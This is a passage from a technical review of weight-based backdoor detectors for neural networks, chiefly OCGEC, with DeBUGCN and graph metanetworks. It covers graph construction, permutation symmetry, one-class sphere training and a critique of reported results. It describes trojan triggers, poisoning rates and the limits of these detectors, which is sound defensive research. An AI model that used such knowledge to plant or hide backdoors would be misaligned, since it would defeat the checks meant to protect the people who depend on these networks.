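Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, two hidden units, A and B, and one output. A computes ReLU(2*x*₁ + 0*x*₂), B computes ReLU(−*x*₁ + 4*x*₂), and the output is A + 5B. For the input (1, 1), A is 2, B is 3 and the output is 17. Swapping the order of A and B, along with their connections, changes the list of weights, but the output is still A + 5B for every input.

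| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0 | −1, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Units swapped | −1, 4 | 2, 0 | 5, 1 |

The squared distance between the two lists is 82. Changing the output's weight on B from 5 to 6 moves the list by a squared distance of only 1, although that change does affect what the network computes.

The units in a 32-unit layer can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, and the random start of training determines which order a network ends up with. This order is one source of the harmless variation between clean networks that can hide a backdoor. Another is the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* that weights are only a proxy for the function a network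 computes, since different weights can produce identical behaviour.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each node has a list of numbers called its features. A graph neural network updates these features in rounds. In each round, every node combines the messages from its neighbours and uses the result to update its own features. After two rounds, a node's features depend on nodes up to two steps away. Averaging the features over all nodes then gives one vector for the whole graph, called the graph embedding.

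OCGEC uses a type of graph neural network called a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). Its standard update for a node *v* in round *k* is:

*h*ᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = MLP⁽ᵏ⁾((1 + *ε*⁽ᵏ⁾) *h*ᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Σ *h*ᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

The sum runs over the neighbours *u* of *v*. The vector *h*ᵥ⁽⁰⁾ holds the node's original features, and *ε* sets how much the node's own features count relative to its neighbours'. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network adjusted during training.

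Renumbering a graph's nodes doesn't change its embedding, because the sums and averages used to compute it don't depend on the order of their terms. This makes graphs attractive for analyzing a network's weights. But the embedding can still change if reordering the network's units also changes the features inside a node.

### How OCGEC builds its graph

OCGEC is designed mainly for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer contains filters, small grids of weights that slide across an image. Each filter produces one new image, called a channel, and each filter in the next layer reads all of those channels. Jiang and colleagues make one node for each filter and use the filter's weights as the node's features. They draw an edge from each node to every node in the next layer.

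For example, suppose a network for greyscale images has two filters in its first layer and three in its second, all 3 × 3.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2 | 3 |
| Channels each filter reads | 1 | 2 |
| Features per node | 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |

The graph has five nodes and 2 × 3 = 6 edges. Its features contain all 72 weights of the two layers.

The nodes in layer 1 have 9 features and those in layer 2 have 18, but a GIN needs every node to have the same number. Jiang and colleagues define a single feature length, the number of channels times the width and height of the filter, as if it were the same in every layer. They don't explain in either version of their paper what they do when it differs. In the first version they call the feature matrix "huge and sparse", which suggests that they fill up the shorter lists with zeros. In the example this would add nine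 zeros to each layer 1 node. In a large network nearly all the features of the early nodes would be zeros, since a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights and a filter in the last layers of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 4,608.

The definition of the graph leaves out some of the model's features, although Jiang and colleagues say that the conversion preserves them all. The first version of the paper includes each filter's bias in its features, while the second mentions only weights and omits batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. Edges join only consecutive layers, so the graph can't represent the connections in ResNet-18 that skip layers. Jiang and colleagues tested OCGEC on ResNet-18 and, for speech, on recurrent networks, which have no convolutional filters, but they don't describe how they converted either.

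### The edges carry little information

Every filter in a layer has edges to the same filters in the neighbouring layers, so all the filters in a layer receive the same sum in the GIN update. If *S* is the sum of the layer 1 features, then after one round a layer 2 filter with features *x* has the vector MLP((1 + *ε*)*x* + *S*), and *S* is the same for all three filters. If messages also travel backwards, which Jiang and colleagues don't specify, the sum each filter receives also includes the features of the next layer. The sum doesn't show which earlier filters a filter relies on most.

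The edges are also identical in every network with the same architecture, clean or backdoored, so any sign of a backdoor has to be in the node features. A program could get the same result without the edges by adding up the features in each layer and passing the totals to the next layer. The edges convey only the order of the layers. Jiang and colleagues come close to this conclusion in the first version of their paper, where they write that the connections do not affect the extraction of backdoor features. They didn't test OCGEC without the edges, so how much the graph contributes to its results is unknown.

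One result in the paper's comparison of features is hard to reconcile with this account. Besides principal component analysis, the researchers tried DeepWalk, an older method that computes node vectors from random walks along the edges. DeepWalk normally ignores node features, so on graphs with identical edges it should do no better than guessing. The paper reports an AUC between 69.65% and 75.37% on three tasks. If the researchers used their usual 128 networks of each kind, guessing would rarely give more than about 57%. They may have adapted DeepWalk to use the weights, but the paper doesn't report this.

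### Reordering filters changes the node features

Reordering the filters in one layer also reorders the next layer's input channels. Each filter in the next layer must then store its weights in a different order, and OCGEC lists the node's features in that stored order.

The small network from the beginning of this section shows the effect if its units are treated as 1 × 1 filters. Filter A has the features (2, 0), filter B has (−1, 4), and the output filter has (1, 5). Swapping A and B doesn't change their own features, and the GIN's output doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. But the output filter's features become (5, 1), because its first feature is its weight on whichever filter comes first.

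To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses *ε* = 0, forward-only messages, and an MLP that returns its input unchanged. OCGEC averages the node vectors within each layer and joins the averages together.

| | Layer 1 average | Layer 2 after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, 2) | (1, 5) + (1, 4) = (2, 9) |
| A and B swapped | (0.5, 2) | (5, 1) + (1, 4) = (6, 5) |

The two networks behave identically, but the squared distance between their embeddings is 32. In a deeper network, this can happen in every layer except the first, whose input channels are the fixed colours of the image.

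OCGEC may work despite this. Its 2,048 clean training networks start from different random weights, so their filters come in different orders, and training the detector pulls their embeddings together. That should favour properties that reordering doesn't affect, such as the overall size of a filter's weights. But the detector has to learn this from examples, and 2,048 networks cover almost none of the possible orders. A simple check is to shuffle a clean network's filters, adjust the next layer to match, and see whether its suspicion score changes. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a check.

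### Putting the weights on the edges

A weight connects two units, so it belongs more naturally on an edge than on a node. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) describes a family of graphs of this kind. Each channel is a node, with its bias as a feature. Each pair of channels that a layer connects has an edge, whose features are the weights between them.

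In the example with two and three filters, this gives six nodes, including one for the input channel. There are 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 edges with nine weights each, or 72 weights in all. An edge's feature length depends only on the width and height of the filters, so it doesn't grow with the number of channels.

Reordering is now harmless. In the small network, the weight 5 stays on the edge from B to the output wherever B appears in the list. Suppose both input nodes start with the value 1 and each message is the sender's value multiplied by the weight on the edge. A then receives 2, B receives 3, and the output receives 1 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 17, before and after the swap. (It is also the network's own answer to the input (1, 1), because these messages follow the network's own arithmetic.)

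The graph also needs labels, because a graph neural network would otherwise treat all nodes as interchangeable. Swapping a unit in layer 1 with one in layer 3, or the red input channel with the green one, would change what the original network computes. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore give each group of interchangeable nodes its own label.

The disadvantage is that the graphs are large. The graph for ResNet-18 has 10,125 nodes and about 1.4 million edges. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained a graph neural network on such graphs, a 64-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory beyond three rounds of message passing.

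### DeBUGCN

In *DeBUGCN*, Vartak, Hossain and Oates (2025) avoid most of this overhead by using only one or two layers. Their detector always uses the last layer, which turns the network's final features into a score for each class. They argue that an attacker may hide a backdoor anywhere, but the wrong answer still has to pass through the last layer.

The last layer's graph has a node for each unit that feeds into the layer and a node for each class, with an edge from every unit to every class. Each edge carries its weight. Each node's features are statistics of the weights on its edges: the mean, minimum, maximum and sum, and the five counts and six boundaries of a five-bin histogram. Vartak and colleagues also add the constant 1, the number of edges and a flag for whether the node is a unit or a class. They tried five combinations of these features, with 5 to 18 per node. The statistics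 don't depend on the order of the weights, so this graph avoids the second problem with OCGEC's graph.

Some versions add a graph of the first convolutional layer. The "flat" design has one node per filter, with the filter's weights as features. The "2D" design has one node per weight, arranges each filter's weights in a grid and links the filters through their centres. Both designs link each filter to the next one in the list, so the graph depends on the filters' arbitrary order, whereas OCGEC's edges do not depend on that order.

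The detector applies three rounds of message passing to each graph, averages the resulting features over the nodes and passes the average to a classifier, which labels the network clean or backdoored. In the basic form of message passing, the detector multiplies each node's features by one learned matrix and its neighbours' features by another, combines the neighbours' results, and joins them to the node's own. Training is supervised, so the detector needs labelled backdoored networks, which OCGEC does not.

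For handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), Vartak and colleagues trained networks to read a 0 with a white 4 × 4 square on it as a 9. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks to label an aeroplane with a red square as a truck. The square is always in the bottom right corner in the "static" sets and in a random position in the "dynamic" sets. They also used 752 networks that the TrojAI programme had built to classify artificial traffic signs, with triggers of various colours, shapes and sizes. For each set, they trained the detector on about 80% of the networks and tested it on the rest. The table gives the best test accuracy (the share of networks labelled correctly) for each kind of graph. Accuracy isn't comparable with AUC.

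| Set of networks | Clean | Backdoored | Last layer only | First layer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, static | 400 | 400 | 98.13% | 98.38% |
| MNIST, dynamic | 400 | 400 | 99.75% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10, static | 150 | 150 | 99.33% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10, dynamic | 150 | 150 | 99.90% | 99.67% |
| TrojAI, ResNet-50 | 160 | 273 | 87.59% | 86.67% |
| TrojAI, DenseNet-121 | 175 | 144 | 84.06% | 83.75% |
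| TrojAI, both | 335 | 417 | 83.44% | 85.43% |

The scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are less impressive than they look, because every backdoored network within each set has the same square and the same pair of classes. The detector was therefore tested on the backdoor it had trained on. Accuracy is 12 to 16 points lower on the TrojAI networks, which are a harder test. A detector that called every TrojAI ResNet-50 backdoored would be right 63% of the time.

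The figures are also the best of several attempts. Vartak and colleagues ran five sets of features with each kind of graph, and on the full TrojAI set the results range from 70.60% to 85.43%. They don't mention a separate set of networks for choosing between versions, so the best result is probably somewhat optimistic. On the static CIFAR-10 set, the best versions correctly classified about 82% to 88% of the networks they had trained on and more than 99% of the test networks, which is odd because detectors normally do better on their training examples. The training figure may be an average that includes early, poor rounds of training, but Vartak and colleagues don't explain the gap.

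Adding the first layer improves accuracy on four of the seven sets in the table, by at most two percentage points, and slightly lowers it on the other three, though the paper reports an improvement on almost all of them. Most of the signal seems to be in the last layer.

The histogram made a larger difference. With only the mean, minimum and maximum as statistics, accuracy on the TrojAI ResNet-50 networks was 59.54%, worse than calling every network backdoored. Adding the histogram raised it to 87.59%. When Vartak and colleagues plotted the last-layer weights of a few networks, the clean and backdoored networks differed in how extreme their weights were in some pairs but not all. The histogram's value depends on the set of networks, since the best version for the two TrojAI architectures combined didn't use it.

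Vartak and colleagues also tested reordering. They swapped 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of units in the second-to-last layer, along with their outgoing weights, and ran the detector again on the static MNIST networks. Accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 97.63% for the same design without swaps. They present this as evidence of robustness, but accuracy shouldn't have dropped. The node features don't depend on order, and the weights move with their edges, so a trained detector should give every reordered network the same score as before. Accuracy on the training networks fell even further, from 96.59% to 80%. They may have retrained the detector and got a worse run, or the swaps may not have preserved the graph exactly.

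They also describe DeBUGCN as model-agnostic because it handled ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks together. But it had trained on examples of both, and they didn't test it on an architecture missing from the training set. The evidence for its speed is stronger, since it took 519 seconds on average on the full TrojAI set, about half as long as the fastest other detector they timed.

OCGEC, which Jiang and colleagues posted in December 2023, turned a network into a graph and used a graph neural network to detect a backdoor before *DeBUGCN* did. *DeBUGCN* doesn't cite OCGEC, and Vartak and colleagues believe that no earlier work had represented networks as graphs and used graph convolutional networks to find backdoors. Their claim holds only in a narrow sense, because OCGEC uses a GIN, which is a different type of graph neural network from a graph convolutional network.

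### Networks designed to ignore reordering

Some researchers have built the reordering symmetry into networks that take other networks' weights as input, usually for purposes other than security, such as predicting a classifier's accuracy. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) introduces equivariant layers, which means that reordering the input network's units reorders the outputs for those units in the same way and changes nothing else. Averaging over the units at the end then gives a result that doesn't depend on their order. The paper appeared ten months before OCGEC, but it left architectures such as ResNet to future work.

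One such layer, which Kalogeropoulos and colleagues use in some of their models, updates each weight from its own value and the averages of its row, its column and the whole matrix. In the small network, the first layer's weights form a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (−1, 4). For the weight 4, the three averages are 1.5, 2 and 1.25. Swapping the two rows moves this weight but doesn't change its averages, so it receives the same update.

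In a full network, the rows of one matrix correspond to the columns of the next, so the two also have to change together. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) automates this for any collection of weights whose symmetries the user describes. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains that the user does this by giving matching labels to the dimensions that have to change together. OCGEC's node features don't link one layer's filters to the next layer's channels in this way.

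Graphs with weights on the edges provide the link automatically. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) and Kofinas and colleagues (2024) each introduced a design of this kind at about the same time as OCGEC. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* that all the prominent networks with this permutation symmetry can represent the same functions, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much compute they need and how easily they learn.

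*Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) mentions two simpler remedies that earlier researchers had used: training on randomly reordered copies of each network, and starting every network from the same initial weights. The first would be easy to add to OCGEC, but the second wouldn't help an inspector, who can't choose the starting weights of someone else's network.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues have since applied the symmetry-respecting approach to backdoors. They trained 200 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three triggers: a patch, a blend and the warp of Nguyen and Tran. They then trained detectors on networks labelled as clean or backdoored. The simplest detector uses only summary statistics of each layer's weights, without a graph. The "flat" detectors pass messages between individual channels. The "hierarchical" detectors do this briefly, then merge each layer into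 a single node and continue passing messages on the much smaller graph.

| Detector | Patch, AUC | Blend, AUC | Warp, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Flat graph network | 97.7% | 45.4% | 55.3% |
| Flat graph transformer | 97.8% | 43.0% | 57.8% |
| Hierarchical graph network | 89.6% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Hierarchical with graph transformer | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

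Both flat detectors respect the reordering symmetry and use every weight, but did about as well as guessing on blends and warps, so a good representation is not enough by itself. On blends, the flat graph network flagged every network. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple statistics are less prone to overfitting when training examples are scarce, and that the hierarchical detectors benefit from combining information across distant layers. The second explanation is plausible because messages need up to 18 steps to cross the full ResNet-18 graph, but memory limits allowed only a few rounds of message passing.

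The layer statistics worked well, which fits what Vartak and colleagues found with their histograms. In both experiments, backdoored networks differed from clean ones in the overall distribution of their weights, which a detector can measure without knowing how individual filters connect. The amount of training data and the training settings can also affect these statistics, so a high AUC is good evidence of a backdoor signal only if the clean and backdoored networks were otherwise trained alike. Both teams also relied on labelled backdoored networks, so it is unclear how well these representations would work for a detector that learns only from clean networks.

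## How does the one-class graph detector learn and decide?

A defender who uses OCGEC starts with the suspect network's weights and a small set of clean, labelled examples for the same task. Jiang and colleagues allow her 2% of the usual dataset. For film reviews that is about 200 sentences, and for German traffic signs about 1,000 pictures spread over 43 kinds of sign. (The first version of their paper calls OCGEC "data-free", which is hard to square with this.)

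She trains 2,048 clean shadow models on these examples. Because they all train on the same data, she varies their initial weights, the step size of their training updates and the number of passes they make through the data. Someone else trained the suspect network with settings she doesn't know, and without this variety the detector might treat only one set of training settings as clean. The shadow models are poor classifiers, with about 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues accept this because a defender can rarely get more data and because good networks take longer to train. They expect the number of shadow models to make up for their poor quality.

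### Pre-training the encoder

The defender converts each shadow model to a graph with one node per filter. A node can have thousands of features, so OCGEC uses an encoder, a two-layer GIN, to reduce each node to a short vector. The vector has 32 numbers for the small CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks and 512 for the speech networks.

OCGEC first trains the encoder for up to 50 passes as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder compresses an input and a decoder tries to rebuild it from the compressed form. An autoencoder with enough capacity can succeed by copying the input, without learning anything useful. To prevent this, OCGEC sets the features of a random 75% of the nodes to zero in each pass, and the decoder, which is also a GIN, has to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph.

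The training loss is the scaled cosine error:

error = (1/|*M*|) Σ (1 − cos(*x*ᵥ, *x′*ᵥ))^*γ*, with *γ* ≥ 1

The sum runs over the set *M* of masked nodes. *x*ᵥ is a node's true feature vector and *x′*ᵥ is the decoder's reconstruction of it. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The power *γ* reduces the weight of nodes that the decoder reconstructs well.

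| Cosine | 1 − cosine | Error with *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Without the power, the worse reconstruction counts 5 times as much as the better one. With *γ* = 2, it counts 25 times as much, so training concentrates on it. Jiang and colleagues don't state which *γ* they used.

Most of this design comes from *GraphMAE* (Hou, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a method for pre-training on graphs such as molecules and citation networks. They chose the cosine because the usual squared error is sensitive to the length of the feature vectors and to extreme values in a few features. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so a decoder that returns (10, 20) for (1, 2) gets a perfect score. This has a drawback for backdoor detection. The size of a network's weights can help to reveal a backdoor, as the detectors based on layer statistics showed, but pre-training doesn't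 reward the encoder for preserving it. The encoder still receives the full weights, so the later one-class training can use their size.

Jiang and colleagues describe their autoencoder as an improved GraphMAE, but GraphMAE already had some of the improvements. The first version of their paper presents the GIN decoder as their choice over a simpler network, but Hou and colleagues had already used one in GraphMAE for classifying whole graphs. The scaled cosine error also comes from GraphMAE. The clearest change to the pre-training is that OCGEC replaces a hidden node's features with zeros, while GraphMAE replaces them with a vector it learns during training.

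OCGEC's formulas also leave out GraphMAE's second masking step, which masks the same nodes again before decoding so that the decoder has to rely on their neighbours. When Hou and colleagues tested GraphMAE on MUTAG, a small set of molecule graphs, accuracy was 88.19% with the full method, 86.29% without the second masking and 82.58% without the first.

The reconstruction task is also much harder on OCGEC's graphs than on the ones GraphMAE was built for. Two masked papers in a citation network usually have different neighbours, which the decoder can use to tell them apart. In OCGEC's graph, all filters in a layer have the same neighbours, and masking gives the masked filters the same features. A GIN therefore computes the same vector for every masked filter in a layer, and the decoder predicts the same features for all of them, apart from any random noise added in training.

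Suppose the mask hides both filters of the small network in the previous section, A with features (2, 0) and B with (−1, 4). Their directions are 104° apart, so the best single guess lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.62 with each. In a layer of 32 filters, the mask hides about 24. If those 24 were all perpendicular to one another, no single guess could have an average cosine with them above 1/√24, or about 0.20.

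So pre-training can teach the encoder something about the typical filter in each layer, but very little about individual filters. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate their decoder's reconstructions are. In the first version of their paper, the formula for the reconstruction error includes only the masked nodes, but in the second it includes all nodes. If the unmasked nodes do count, the autoencoder can reduce its error by copying them, which masking is meant to prevent.

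### From filters to a graph embedding

After pre-training, the defender discards the decoder and runs each graph through the encoder without a mask. She then averages the node vectors within each layer and joins the averages end to end to form the graph embedding. In the small network, the layer 1 average was (0.5, 2) and the layer 2 average was (2, 9), so the embedding is (0.5, 2, 2, 9).

A plain average over all three nodes would give (1, 4.33), which mixes the two layers. It would also give more weight to layers with more filters. In ResNet-18, the last group of layers has more than half the filters, so it would dominate the average.

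Averaging within a layer can still hide a backdoor that affects only a few filters. If the backdoor changes one filter's vector in a layer of 512, the layer's average moves by 1/512 of that change. The GIN partly compensates by summing the vectors of neighbouring filters instead of averaging them. A change to one filter's vector before the encoder's last round of message passing is therefore added in full to the sum for every filter in the next layer.

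The length of the embedding depends on the number of layers. A network with four layers and 32 numbers per node has an embedding of 128 numbers, and one with five layers has 160. The defender can't measure the distance between embeddings of different lengths, so she needs a separate sphere for each architecture.

### Fitting the sphere

The last stage of training adjusts the encoder and fits a sphere around the embeddings of the clean networks. If *z*ᵢ is the embedding of shadow model *i*, *k* is the number of shadow models and *W* is the encoder's weights, the objective is:

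minimise over *W*, *c* and *R*: *R*² + (1/*νk*) Σ max(0, ‖*z*ᵢ − *c*‖² − *R*²) + (*λ*/2)‖*W*‖²

This is the soft-boundary objective of Deep SVDD, with a graph encoder as the network and with the centre *c* added to the quantities that training may change. Jiang and colleagues start from the pre-trained weights, set *R* to zero and place *c* at the mean of the embeddings. Each round of training then has four steps:

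1. Compute each shadow model's squared distance from *c*.
2. Compute the loss and adjust *W* to reduce it.
3. Run the graphs through the adjusted encoder and move *c* to the mean of the new embeddings.
4. Set the radius so that a share *ν* of the distances from step 1 fall outside it.

With *ν* = 0.05, the fourth step sets the radius at the 95th percentile, which leaves about 102 of the 2,048 shadow models outside. Ruff and colleagues search for the best radius instead, but the percentile gives essentially the same radius because the best one leaves at most a fraction *ν* of the training points outside.

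To judge a suspect network, the defender converts it to a graph, computes its embedding *z* with the trained encoder and calls it backdoored if ‖*z* − *c*‖² > *R*². She doesn't need to run the suspect network on any input.

The real false positive rate will probably be higher than *ν*, the rate the rule appears to set. Training pulls the shadow models towards the centre, but not clean networks that were left out of training. The radius is also slightly out of date, because the program calculates it from distances measured before the last change to the encoder and the centre. A defender could avoid both problems by holding back some clean shadow models and setting the radius from their distances after training. Jiang and colleagues don't report the *ν* they used or the false positive rate that resulted. Their main results are AUCs, which don't test the radius.

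### Two versions of the algorithm

Jiang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 4 December 2023 and the second on 7 April 2024, and the two describe different algorithms.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Fixed at the first mean | Recomputed every round |
| Radius | None | Set by percentile every round |
| Embedding in the objective | Average over all nodes | Averages of each layer, joined |
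| Output of training | Encoder and centre | Encoder, centre and radius |

The first version minimises the average squared distance from the centre, like the simpler variant of Deep SVDD. Jiang and colleagues say that this gives a boundary with no clean network outside it. However, the algorithm never computes a boundary, so a defender could rank several networks by suspicion but would have no rule for accepting or rejecting one. The second version adds such a rule.

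The AUCs in the two versions are identical to the second decimal place, in both the main results and the ablations. Two algorithms that differ this much would almost never produce the same figures. Either the researchers changed the algorithm in the paper without repeating the experiments, or they used the same algorithm throughout and described it inaccurately in one version. A reader can't tell from the papers which algorithm produced the results.

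### Could the sphere collapse?

The choice of algorithm affects the risk of hypersphere collapse, in which the encoder maps every network to the centre. The second version of OCGEC breaks Ruff and colleagues' rule that the centre must stay fixed. Neither version specifies whether the encoder avoids bias terms and bounded activation functions, as their other two rules require. A GIN normally has bias terms, and if this one does, it could collapse even with the first version's fixed centre.

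Recomputing the centre can give the same result as letting training choose it freely, even though each update to the encoder treats the centre as fixed. Suppose the encoder multiplies a single feature by one weight, *w*, and three clean networks have the feature values 1, 2 and 3. With *w* = 1, the centre is at 2. If we ignore the radius, each round sets *w* to minimise the total squared distance from the current centre.

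| Round | *w*, centre fixed | Total squared distance | *w*, centre recomputed | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.71 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

With a fixed centre, *w* settles at 6/7 after one round, because shrinking it further would move the embeddings away from the centre. If the centre moves with the embeddings, every round multiplies *w* by 6/7, so *w* approaches zero.

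Shrinking *w* does not by itself harm detection. If a suspect network has the feature 6, its squared distance from the centre is 16 times that of the furthest clean network, and this ratio is the same for every *w* above zero. But a real encoder has many weights and doesn't shrink them all equally. Detection can suffer because nothing in the objective keeps the weights that respond to a backdoor from shrinking more than the rest.

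In practice, several things limit the risk. Training starts from pre-trained weights, which already give different networks different embeddings, and lasts for at most ten rounds. The algorithm as written makes only one update per round, with a learning rate of 0.001. The optimiser, a version of Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate in each update, so ten updates would barely alter the encoder. (If the researchers split the graphs into small batches, as is usual, there would be many more updates, but they don't give a batch size.)

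Jiang and colleagues also stop training early if two rounds pass without improvement, which they judge by both the loss and the AUC on the test set. Collapse shows up in the AUC but not in the loss, which falls as the sphere shrinks to a point. However, a defender needs labelled backdoored networks to compute the AUC, and OCGEC is meant for people who have none, so she would have only the loss and the ten-round limit to decide when to stop.

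The reported AUCs are far above 50%, so a complete collapse can't have happened in those tests. Jiang and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 made little difference, although larger steps should cause a collapse sooner. This is mildly reassuring, but early stopping on the test AUC could have hidden a collapse. It would be safer to fix the centre, as in the first version, and remove the biases.

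### Which parts of the detector matter

An ablation changes one part of a method to test how much that part matters. The most informative one here replaces the feature extractor. The researchers gave features from four other methods to a one-class classifier and compared the results with those of the full OCGEC, using patch backdoors on three tasks.

| Feature extractor | CIFAR-10, AUC | Speech, AUC | Film reviews, AUC |
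|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 50% or below | 50% or below | 50% or below |
| VGAE | 60.67% | 57.44% | 72.21% |
| DeepWalk | 73.82% | 69.65% | 75.37% |
| GraphMAE | 84.36% | 90.16% | 87.92% |
| OCGEC | 93.36% | 94.53% | 93.75% |

VGAE is an autoencoder that learns by predicting which nodes have an edge between them. The edges in OCGEC's graph contain no information about a network's weights, so VGAE's low scores are unsurprising. Both methods that learn by reconstructing the weights score much higher.

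OCGEC beats the original GraphMAE by 4 to 9 points of AUC. With 128 networks of each kind, an AUC near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain on CIFAR-10 but could explain the gain on speech. Jiang and colleagues credit their improved autoencoder, but the two methods may differ in several ways at once, including the mask, the averaging by layer and the joint training of the encoder and the sphere. The researchers didn't test these differences separately. They also didn't run OCGEC without pre-training, which would have been a useful test because the decoder can recover so little about individual filters.

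Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the encoder's vectors from 8 numbers to 1,024, and the AUC stayed almost the same. They take this as a sign that their classifier can handle long vectors. The difference between the clean and backdoored networks in their tests may also be fairly coarse, if 8 numbers per layer are enough to capture it.

The number of shadow models mattered more. On traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the AUC was already good with a few shadow models and kept rising as the researchers added more.

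### The cost to a user

Training the shadow models takes most of the computation. Jiang and colleagues don't report how long it took, but at the rate Xu and colleagues reported for their digit networks, training 2,048 models would take about seven hours on one graphics card. This is practical for small networks, but the time grows with the suspect network's size because the shadow models have to share its architecture.

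For six larger architectures, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, Jiang and colleagues reduced the number of clean shadow models to 200 per architecture but increased the data to 10% of CIFAR-10, or about 5,000 images. A defender with one suspect ResNet-18 would therefore need five times as many clean examples as in the main experiments and would have to train 200 networks of the same design. If OCGEC pads the shorter feature lists with zeros, the graph of a ResNet-18 has about 4,800 nodes with 4,608 features each, or 22 million numbers in total, about twice as many as the network has weights.

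A new task needs new shadow models too, even if the architecture stays the same. An organisation that receives many networks of one design for one task can train the shadow models once, and each further check then takes only a single pass through the encoder. But someone who has downloaded a single network has to train hundreds or thousands of others to check it.

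## How well does the one-class graph detector work, and how sound is the evidence?

Jiang and colleagues tested OCGEC on networks for four tasks, each with its own data: German traffic signs (GTSRB, 51,839 pictures), CIFAR-10 photographs, ten spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop", and 10,662 sentences from film reviews. For each kind of attack, they trained 128 backdoored networks and tested the detector on these and 128 clean ones.

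The experiments used four kinds of attack. The patches covered 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels of an image, 0.15 to 0.3 seconds of a recording, or one or two words of a review. The blends spread a faint pattern over the whole input. The jumbo attack, from Xu and colleagues, draws the trigger's size and pattern from a much wider range. The fourth attack was Nguyen and Tran's warp. The poisoning rate varied at random between 5% and 50%, so even the most lightly poisoned traffic-sign networks were trained on about 1,300 poisoned pictures. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the detector works against an attacker who uses only a few.

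Each cell of the table shows OCGEC's AUC, followed by the best AUC among six other detectors that Jiang and colleagues ran on the same task.

| Task | Patch | Blend | Jumbo | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 97.27 / 94.14 | 88.19 / 89.84 | 99.09 / 92.57 | 99.61 / 92.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.36 / 90.23 | 85.94 / 88.28 | 98.42 / 87.50 | 100 / 90.23 |
| Speech | 94.53 / 91.41 | 91.41 / 96.48 | 98.23 / 95.71 | 96.50 / 84.38 |
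| Film reviews | 93.75 / 95.31 | none | 92.97 / 92.57 | 100 / 88.28 |

OCGEC's AUC averages 95.3% over the 15 settings and is the highest of the seven detectors in 11 of them. The abstract mentions AUCs of more than 98%, but only six of the 15 are that high, and all six are for jumbo attacks or warps. Blends are the hardest for OCGEC, with an average of 88.5%, and another detector did better on all three sets. The supervised detector of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found blends in ResNet-18 networks with an AUC of 99.9% from layer statistics alone, so the weights of a network with a blend backdoor can contain a strong signal, and OCGEC seems to miss part of it.

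The jumbo results are surprisingly high. If a set of backdoored networks mixes two kinds of trigger, its AUC is the weighted average of the AUCs for each kind, as long as the clean networks stay the same. A mixture of the patches and blends in the CIFAR-10 tests would therefore have an AUC between 85.94% and 93.36%, but the AUC for the jumbo networks was 98.42%. The jumbo networks must include many triggers that are easier to detect, perhaps because they are larger, though Jiang and colleagues don't break the results down by size.

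### The other detectors

Beating the best of six detectors is a demanding standard, but three of the six were not designed to judge whole networks. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in a training set, and STRIP tests single inputs. Jiang and colleagues adapted all three, in the case of Spectral Signatures by averaging the scores of all the training examples. Xu and colleagues had made similar changes in their own tests and warned that it would be unfair to conclude from the results that Spectral Signatures and STRIP work poorly. The other three detectors were Neural Cleanse, the one-class version of MNTD, and ABD, which relies on how triggers are arranged in space.

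The comparison leaves out the jumbo version of MNTD, which trains on both clean and backdoored networks and was the strongest detector in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two teams tested six of the same combinations of task and attack, including one with all-to-all backdoors. Jumbo MNTD has the higher published AUC in four of them. On speech blends, for example, it scores 99.83% and OCGEC scores 91.41%. Each team trained its own networks, so this comparison between papers is rough. It still contradicts Jiang and colleagues' claim, in the first version of the OCGEC paper, that their method far exceeds existing ones, even those that train on many clean and backdoored examples.

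OCGEC clearly outperformed the other one-class detector, one-class MNTD, which had a lower AUC in all 15 settings and was at or below chance on warps for three of the four tasks.

### All-to-all attacks and larger networks

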